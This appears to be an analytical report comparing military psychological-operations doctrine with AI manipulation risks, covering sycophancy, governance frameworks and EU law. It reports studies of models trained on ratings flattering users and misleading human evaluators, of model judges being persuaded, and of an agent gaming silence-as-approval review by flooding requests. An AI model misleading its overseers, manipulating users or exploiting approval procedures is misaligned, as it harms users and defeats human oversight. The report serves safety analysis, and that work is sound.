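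OpenAI's account is good evidence that training on approval can go wrong in a real product, but not that it leads models to target susceptible users. OpenAI described a general change in the model's manner. The closest it came to describing targeting was saying that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, and it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

### Flattery and dependence in real users

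Real people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them.

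People who received endorsement rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted the model more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return to it. The experiment had no neutral group, so disapproval may have caused some of the difference by making the other group more apologetic. Saying they would return to the model is weak evidence that people depend on it.

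Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone" can be susceptible, because the effects of flattery persisted after they accounted for age, personality and similar traits. If they are right, a model can do harm by flattering everybody, without singling anyone out. In one experiment, though, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

Ratings from ordinary use support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead authors worked at the time. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe risk, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

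In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when people had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. This makes sense, since people cannot mark a chatbot down for a harm they haven't noticed. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better conversation.

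Sharma and colleagues also tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking the replies it scored highest did not much change how often risky replies appeared on prompts designed to invite them. A developer can therefore avoid much of the bias in raw user ratings, but a general preference for good replies may not be enough to remove the problem.

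### The worksheet that nobody fills in

Most of the Army's categories have some counterpart in this kind of training:

| Army category | Counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting objective | A high rating | Nobody decides what the user should do or believe |
| Vulnerability | A wish for validation, or an inability to see errors | The model may respond only to a cue, such as a favourite colour |
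| Susceptibility rating | A learned tendency to treat some users differently | There is no written score or explanation |
| Audience effectiveness | The ability to click a button | Every user who can rate replies has it |
| Posttest | The rating again | The result changes the next version of the model directly |

Army planners write the objective first, then estimate who will respond, and later check what people did. Because these steps are separate, planners can discover that people loved a leaflet but ignored its advice. Training on user approval uses the same ratings to define success, identify who responds, judge the message and revise it. A developer who collects only ratings cannot tell whether users followed the advice in a response they liked.

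The Army also requires a source for each condition on the worksheet. If an analyst proposed targeting people who like red, a reviewer would ask why. Training a model produces no such record to review. An investigator has to guess which detail about a user might affect the model's replies, then compare its replies to pairs of users who differ only in that detail.

Some newer systems do explicitly predict how each person will respond. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes using a model to predict a particular user's response from that user's history, then using the predictions to train a smaller model. The predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with users' ratings, whereas the Army's manual doesn't require any such check of its susceptibility ratings. Predictions like these could make exploitation more precise, but a developer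 could also search them for users who are likely to approve of bad advice.

The comparison with doctrine is weakest in its evidence for targeting, because the gameable users were simulated and the researchers decided what those users would reward. Studies of real users support the premise that people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them, but do not show that a commercial model has learned from ratings to single those people out.

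### Does manipulation require intent?

Some people would say that the model in the therapy setting gave harmful advice but did not manipulate anyone, because a reward for approval is not an intention to influence. In ordinary speech, manipulation has a purpose. Without that condition, a sad song that led someone to call a former partner might count as manipulation. Intent also separates a swindler from an honest adviser who makes a mistake.

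The model's written reasoning does not settle whether it had an intention. Williams and colleagues asked it to explain its goals before it replied to the restaurant owner, and it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". However, they had repeatedly pressed it for motives in the prompt, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the reply. Its explanations nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

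The opposing view is that manipulation depends on how the influence works. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, recognises both intentional manipulation, which designers build into a system's goals, and unintentional manipulation, which emerges as the system interacts with someone. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) proposes testing whether messages sent when a user tries to leave prolong the conversation without making it more enjoyable, which can be done without knowing the chatbot's intentions.

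This view suits a threat model better, and it also handles the example of the sad song. The model's encouragement came about because similar replies had won approval from similar users, whereas the song doesn't exist because it makes people call their former partners. Some orchids attract male bees by resembling females because that resemblance worked on earlier bees, though no orchid intends it. Training can similarly shape a reply to exploit someone without the model intending it.

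Intent still matters in deciding whom to blame. Many of the users quoted or described in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) thought companies had chosen flattery to keep people engaged, while a few called it a side effect of training. OpenAI described what happened in April 2025 as a mistake. A company that trained on the same kind of ratings today without testing for flattery would have much less excuse, and its internal records could show what it knew about the risk.

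## Overseers as an audience: evaluators misled by the models they judge

Some people judge models as a job, whereas most users who rate a chatbot's replies are not trying to supervise it. Paid raters compare replies, and developers train models on their choices. Testers look for faults, managers decide whether to release the model, and independent evaluators, such as government institutes, check some models. Developers also have models judge other models, because a model can read thousands of replies in the time a person needs to read a few.

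Any of these overseers can accept bad work because it looks good, and a rater who does so teaches the model to produce more of it.

### Three minutes with a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make a model more convincing without making it right more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to imitate people's judgements, because asking people to score every reply would cost too much. They then train the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

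In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and few people could have read that much in the time.

In the programming task, ten students experienced in the language had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed a much larger set of tests, 34 on average.

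The reading model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how the students checked programs.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
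|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true correctness barely changed. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

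Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions, and readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes. After training, the reading model argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more plausible. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the programmers depended more on their few tests.

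### Did ordinary training cause this?

The experiment matters most if its training resembled what developers do. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that resemblance in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They object to this particular experiment, but accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll co-led the earlier study of "gameable" users.

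Chandna and colleagues read the code and found that, during training on the reading task, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The main model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have recognised a correct answer. When they repeated this training, the main model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

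They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full passages to both that model and the reward model. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. With the old shortened passages, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore caused much of the problem, but the choice of model and other changes also mattered.

Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model didn't have the passage because human judges in earlier research didn't have it either. They reply that those judges had other help in telling true arguments from false ones.

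Evaluators who had the full passage still approved more wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, and the critique by Chandna and colleagues doesn't overturn that result. But it seriously weakens the claim that standard training would produce such a model. It weakens the programming result less. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. The experiment had only ten evaluators, so it was not strong evidence by itself.

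A threat model can still use the finding if it states that the danger is greatest when the reward cannot distinguish right answers from convincing ones. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. A developer could recreate the dangerous condition without any software bug by training a model to write long research reports that raters have no time to check.

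### What raters fail to notice

More recent research suggests that ratings and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, a 48 percent increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

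Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal that they have been misled. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI replies and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which stated that Lucifer was a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

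Nobody was trying to persuade these raters, and losing track of which unfamiliar text they preferred is a less serious failure than approving a wrong answer. But their explanations for swapped choices were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write, so a developer relying on the explanations would have had little warning that something was wrong.

A developer's figures can also fail to show such mistakes. When Wu reversed a random 10 percent of the choices in the training data for reward models, the models' accuracy on test pairs fell by less than one percentage point.

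The choice of raters also matters. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. In the Army's terms, choosing raters is audience selection, except that the developer chooses the audience and training then fits the model to it.

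### Experts and go-betweens

Overseers would score very well as a target audience on two of the Army's three ratings. They are accessible because their job is to read the model's output. Their audience effectiveness is high because a few raters can shape a model for all its users, and a handful of managers can release it.

Susceptibility is harder to judge. The Army expects powerful people, its "centers of gravity", to resist persuasion, but power alone doesn't help an overseer spot a bad argument. Expertise might help, but there is little evidence that it does. Wen's evaluators had relevant experience and still made more errors after the model's training, and the study did not compare them with novices or leading experts. The programmers approved fewer wrong outputs than the readers did, but they also had more time and could run the code.

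Expertise may have made the programmers more cautious. When the trained model misled them, they mostly reported 75 percent confidence, while the readers were more often completely certain. A developer could send cases where evaluators report uncertainty to someone with more time.

An organisation can have overseers who are hard to fool and still make the wrong decision. OpenAI, for example, released its flattering GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts.

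Go-betweens matter because a manager cannot read every transcript and has to rely on other people's summaries and scores. Military commanders have the same problem. In an example from the U.S. Army's 2003 manual, staff score three plans on seven criteria, multiply each score by a weight, and get totals of 34, 29 and 23. Simplicity has a weight of 3, so if someone persuaded the staff to raise the second plan's simplicity score from 1 to 3, its total would rise to 35 and overtake the first plan's. The commander would get a different recommendation without hearing the argument that changed it.

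A threat model should list the people and models a decision-maker relies on, and what each can check independently. Five testers who read the same model-written summary provide much less protection than five who examine the work themselves.

### When the judge is a model

American doctrine included machines as targets before language models could judge anything. In 2010, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described information operations as a way to influence or disrupt an adversary's "human and automated decisionmaking". These operations included electronic warfare and computer network operations as well as PSYOP, so a commander could jam or hack a machine and use persuasion only on people. The 2022 joint manual, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), refers to how "humans and automated systems derive meaning from" information. That wording fits a language model,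 which can change its verdict because of an argument in the text it reads.

The Army's audience analysis is a poor fit for model judges because it starts from human needs, such as food, safety and the respect of comrades, which a model does not have. The broader 2024 definition of vulnerability works better because it includes any characteristic that helps to influence behaviour. For a model, that could be a trained habit of agreeing with whoever is talking to it.

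Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have measured how easily models persuade one another. For the first edition of their report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), they instructed one model (the influencer) to change the opinion of another (the voter) over several turns. The voter, always OpenAI's o4-mini, rated its agreement with a statement, such as one on banning disposable plastic, from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers drew the starting opinions from a parallel experiment with 8,913 people.

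Influencers moved the model voter by 2.78 points on average and people by 2.05. They moved the model at least slightly in the intended direction in 76 percent of conversations, and people in 51 percent. The researchers compared final ratings only with initial ones, so some of the change could have come from simply discussing the topic. Because they tested only one model voter, it is also risky to conclude that models in general are easier to persuade than people.

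Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer influencers for the report's February 2026 edition, again against a fixed voter. In a second test, the voter had to support or oppose a proposal, and the influencer tried to get it to choose a particular side.

| Influencer | Average shift in rating | Conversations that shifted the rating as intended | Votes for the intended side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
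| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.97 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.96 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4 | 3.62 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3.37 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

As a baseline for the voting figures in the 2025 edition, the researchers chose the intended side at random and assumed that the voter would end up on it half the time without any persuasion. On that assumption, GPT-5.2 won over about 31 percent of the votes it needed to change, and Doubao about 89 percent.

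Doubao had the lowest success rate at shifting ratings but the highest at winning votes, so a single "persuasiveness score" for a model is hard to defend.

These tests are only indirect evidence about oversight. Whether to ban disposable plastic has no correct answer, so a voter who changes position has not necessarily made a mistake, but an overseer usually has to judge whether a piece of work meets a standard.

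Wu's tests of fifteen model judges are closer to that job. Each judge chose the better of two replies, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine judges almost always corrected the error. In another condition, Wu described the choice accurately but pressed the judge to change it. Across thirteen models, the median judge changed its choice 91 percent of the time. A judge can therefore correctly identify its choice and still abandon it when someone objects.

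Models can also conform to other models' answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes how models revised their answers after seeing those of other models. The study scored each revised answer from 0 to 1 by how strongly it supported a particular false claim. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the average was 0.14 when models saw no other answers, 0.18 when they saw both right and wrong answers, and 0.33 when all the other answers were wrong. Some disagreement seems to protect a model from much of the pressure to conform. This is a good reason not to build a panel of judges that all share the same weaknesses, such as copies of one model, which are closer to a single overseer than to many.

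Training can make models harder to persuade. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on records of how people resist persuasion, and rewarded the models for keeping their positions on topics where those positions were strong. The average shift in position fell by 49 percent for the larger model and about 60 percent for the smaller one. (They report 62 percent for the smaller model, but the eight results they list give 60.) The models kept their scores on general programming and science tests.

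Tests of a judge model's resistance to persuasion don't measure whether it still changes its verdict when it should. A judge that ignored every argument would get a perfect score and be a terrible overseer. A better test would give the judge work with known errors, followed by good arguments in some cases and bad ones in others, and count how often its final verdict is correct.

Developers could easily test directly how susceptible a judge is to persuasion. They can give it the same work with and without a persuasive argument, as many times as they like, and compare its judgments.

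### Side effect or strategy

Wen's models misled their evaluators without being told to, and the reward is enough to explain why. The influencers in Shanghai were instructed to persuade. Neither experiment shows a model manipulating its overseers for an aim of its own, which remains a conjecture.

Wen and colleagues distinguish the "unintended" misleading behaviour they found from misleading behaviour that researchers build into a model on purpose. The two kinds may need different tests. One method of examining a model's internal activity recognised faulty programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but a similar method did little better than chance on Wen's model.

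Models can give answers that contradict what they say elsewhere. The 2025 edition of the Shanghai report includes a test in which researchers asked models neutral questions, then pressured them to answer differently. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its original answer in 94 percent of scorable cases, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 45 percent. This shows that some models will say something false when a prompt pressures them to, but in this test the pressure came from the researchers.

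The Army's idea of audience effectiveness suggests that an investigator could check whether a model's honesty varies with its evaluators' power over its release. A model that has only learned to sound convincing should mislead anyone who judges that kind of work, regardless of their power. It would be much more worrying if a model gave accurate accounts to people with no say over its release and slanted ones to those who could approve it. Even then, the difference could come from instructions or training.

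## Who may authorise influence: military approval, company thresholds and EU law

A commander has to approve the text of a leaflet before an American PSYOP unit drops it. Nobody could approve every reply from a chatbot that writes millions a day, so AI companies and lawmakers instead try to control things such as what a model can do, how it behaves and what harm results.

### Permission from the top

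Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2010 manual, senior Pentagon officials make the first decision, which is whether to approve a PSYOP programme. The Secretary of Defense approves every programme that forms part of a regional commander's operation plan, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy approves the rest, including peacetime programmes. The Pentagon's General Counsel checks all of them against American law and recognised international standards.

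A programme sets limits on the messages soldiers later write. It lists the audiences, themes, permitted media and people who may approve individual products. In wartime the Secretary delegates most product approvals to lower-level commanders, but the Under Secretary keeps the politically sensitive ones. The Joint Chiefs want approval authority at the lowest practical level because a slow decision can make a message useless.

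The law adds some fixed limits. PSYOP forces may not target US citizens anywhere in the world, under any circumstances. The Geneva and Hague conventions forbid injuring an enemy through treachery, which would rule out a safe-conduct pass that led soldiers into an ambush. The Joint Chiefs' list of legal issues, which they describe as incomplete, has no entry for foreign civilians who might be harmed by believing a message.

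The United States' ordinary options are to acknowledge openly that it is the source, admit only to technical help, name a partner country that agrees, wait until an admission is practical, or never acknowledge its part.

In 2019 Congress strengthened the legal basis for clandestine military operations in the information environment by affirming that the Secretary of Defense may conduct them. The provision, which GovInfo reproduces in the notes to the US Code, classes these operations as traditional military activities. This keeps them outside the rules that require the president to authorise covert action personally.

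### Silence by close of business

Each series of messages is also reviewed inside and outside the unit that wrote it. Under the U.S. Army's 2003 manual, an internal board looks at all the products in a series together to check that they make the same argument. The commander of the PSYOP task force then reviews the series and sends it to the headquarters the unit supports.

The Army's sample procedure for that outside review is designed to be fast. At 8 a.m. the task force commander sends the request to the chief of information operations, the political adviser and the military lawyer at the same time. The Army assumes that anyone who has not answered by close of business that day agrees. The request then goes through the operations officer and the chief of staff to the commanding general, or someone the general has chosen, who makes the decision.

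The three advisers can only comment, so their silence does not authorise a leaflet's release. But a general who sees no legal objection may conclude that the lawyer found nothing wrong, when the lawyer may not have reviewed the leaflet. The sample doesn't require anyone to report which advisers failed to reply. It also lets the task force commander answer the advisers' criticisms before the general reads them, without giving the advisers a chance to respond.

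The rule is reasonable because, without it, an overworked adviser could block an urgent warning to civilians by doing nothing. But the procedure guarantees only that reviewers had a chance to object, and assumed agreements are poor evidence that anyone read the series.

Companies could easily adopt the same rule for AI agents, letting an action go ahead unless someone objects in time. An agent could then get approval by sending a hundred requests late in the afternoon, without having to persuade anyone. It would be safer to treat silence as approval only for actions that people can undo, and to give the final approver a list of those who didn't reply.

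### The campaign against Sinovac

In 2020 and 2021 the US military ran a secret campaign in the Philippines to discredit the Covid vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac, which the country relied on heavily at the time. Reuters exposed the campaign in June 2024, and Military.com summarised the findings in *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024). Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. The accounts posed as Filipinos and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". Many posts supported a false claim that the vaccine could be forbidden to Muslims because vaccines sometimes contain pork gelatin.

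Much of this was compatible with the rules, since the audience was foreign, doctrine allows the military to conceal its role, and Congress had just affirmed clandestine operations. The missing check was coordination with the rest of the government. According to Reuters, Mark Esper, who was at the top of the approval chain as Secretary of Defense, had removed that check by signing a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when waging information warfare against China and Russia.

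The main problem was the objective, which closer review of the wording would not have fixed. If a series is meant to make people distrust a vaccine, an evaluator following the manual would count every Filipino who refuses it as a positive impact indicator, and so record the harm as a success.

The Pentagon at first defended its procedures. A spokeswoman, Lisa Lawrence, did not deny the operation and called the process behind such work "deliberate, methodical, and comprehensive". The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), a Reuters report, describes a document dated 25 June, eleven days later, in which the Pentagon conceded "some missteps" to the Philippine government. The Pentagon said it had stopped its messages about vaccines in August 2021 and had greatly improved oversight since 2022.

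This was only a partial admission. Another spokesman, Pete Nguyen, acknowledged that the Pentagon had distributed material about Sinovac's safety and efficacy, but said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the "troubling" posts Reuters cited. He would not say whether contractors or other partners had run those accounts. Unless outsiders can find out who was working for the military, they cannot tell whether anyone with authority approved the posts.

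The military began a wider review of its online operations after outsiders had noticed them. In August 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the research company Graphika described a network of pro-Western fake accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The next month, a Pentagon spokesman confirmed a review but did not accept responsibility for the accounts (Malay Mail, 2022). In *U.S. Influence Operations*, DiResta and Perrino (2022) judged that the covert accounts had achieved too little to justify the risk. Most of the accounts' posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares, and related sites that disclosed their military sponsor seemed to do slightly better.

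Practice appears to have changed since then. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) identified seven Pentagon-linked news sites that seem to reach people through paid advertising instead of fake personas. Posts from the sites' main X accounts had more than 67 million views. But disclosure has weakened. Two of the sites mention US government funding but not the military, and the approval chain behind the network is still unknown.

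One of these sites was aimed at Latin America, and most of its content was accurate. DiResta reviewed 42 of its articles and found one major factual error. The bias was in the choice of stories. About 70 percent of the 553 articles DiResta recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to show China's role in the region favourably. Two dozen users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to check the site's posts. In the replies DiResta read, Grok assessed each claim separately and never identified the American government as the site's funder.

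### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google, whose researchers ran the manipulation study of 10,101 people, has also defined a point at which a model's ability to manipulate becomes a severe risk. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls such points critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

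The definition leaves a lot to judgement. Google labels the level exploratory and does not put a number on "substantially". An odds ratio from an experiment with a dollar at stake is not enough to determine whether a model has reached that level.

Google assesses a new model before its first external release. It also sets an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model does reach that level, the following steps apply:

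1. Google develops safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring and action against abusive accounts.
2. It tests how well they work and estimates the remaining risk.
3. It writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.
4. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Reaching the level therefore does not prevent a release, and the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may consider, among other factors, whether rival models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. That makes sense for a single decision, because holding back one model would then protect few people. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify its own release by pointing to the others.

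Google classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. This category fits a government or a fraudster who directs a persuasive model at many people. A separate level for misalignment covers models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out their seriously undermining human control. A model that persuaded its evaluators to approve it would belong under misalignment.

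The division leaves gaps. A model that learned from user ratings to encourage a few people's addictions has no threat actor behind it and may not be trying to escape oversight. The misuse safeguards are also compulsory only for external releases. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff, but these would not stop a model from influencing the staff.

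### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had a threshold for persuasion until April 2025. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, rated each model's persuasiveness from low to critical. The 2025 framework removed persuasion from the tracked risks, and OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert campaigns. To be tracked under the new framework, a risk must involve severe harm that is sudden or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. A gradual shift in public opinion would not easily meet these conditions.

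Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses on other dangers, such as weapons and automated AI research, and the company treats manipulation mainly as a matter of conduct. Its usage policy forbids influence operations. Under the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude should also be suspicious of any influence that it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover.

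A rule of conduct covers even a single manipulative reply, whereas Google's threshold excludes even frequent manipulation if it is too weak to cause severe harm. However, the rule works only if training makes the model follow it. A capability test is more useful when someone has stolen the model or bypassed its training, because it estimates what the model could do for them.

### What the EU forbids

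Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright, whatever the company's own policy. To establish a breach of the main provision, an authority has to show that:

- the AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
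- people took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
- this caused significant harm to them or to others, or was reasonably likely to

The EU ban does not require proof that anyone intended to cause harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 extend it to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended them to. This could cover the models that learned to exploit susceptible users, which do not fit well into Google's categories.

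The hardest point to prove is likely to be what people would otherwise have decided. Evaluators of the surrender leaflets lacked this information. A randomised experiment can show that a chatbot changes decisions on average, and a company that has tried two versions of its chatbot on real customers may already have this evidence. It is much harder to prove that the chatbot changed a particular customer's decision.

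The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. A chatbot that encourages someone to start using methamphetamine again very likely causes significant harm. A customer who keeps a subscription for another month because a chatbot invented a deadline has probably not been harmed significantly, although consumer law may forbid the lie.

A companion provision bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. It requires a similar distortion of behaviour and the same degree of harm, but not a manipulative technique. These grounds are much narrower than the Army's idea of vulnerability and do not include loneliness, though the main provision could still protect a lonely user.

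The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Article 5 would therefore not stop an armed force from using such a system to repeat the campaign against Sinovac.

The EU also has rules for developers that apply before anyone comes to harm. Developers can show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter, for developers of the most capable models, lists four risks that signatories must always assess, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and report to the EU's AI Office when they put a model on the market.

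The Code names decision-makers, and so takes account of what the Army calls audience effectiveness. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta refused. As a signatory, OpenAI has to assess, for Europe, a risk it dropped from its own framework.

Both sets of rules are in force in December 2026:

| Rules | In force | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 bans | Since 2 February 2025, with fines since 2 August 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
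| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the second set.

### What each system of control examines

| System | What someone judges | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
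| US military approval | Objective, audience, message and attribution | Before release | A harmful objective that senior officials want |
| Google's threshold | What a model could do in the wrong hands | Before external release, and again after major changes | Common manipulation that falls short of severe harm |
| Anthropic's conduct rules | How the model tries to influence people | During training and use | Behaviour that training failed to change |
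| Article 5 | Technique, effect on decisions, and harm | Mostly after the system is in use | Harm that is small or hard to trace |
| Code of Practice | Risk to large populations and important decision-makers | Before release and afterwards | Risks that a developer's own criteria accept |

Companies that deploy chatbots write instructions for the model, which a reviewer could approve in advance, as a general approves a leaflet. For example, a retailer's instruction to stop customers from cancelling includes an objective and an audience, and a lawyer could read it before the chatbot talks to any customers. None of the AI rules described here requires this review.

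Such a review would not be enough on its own, because the model in Google DeepMind's study sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to. Someone would still need to read a sample of the conversations.
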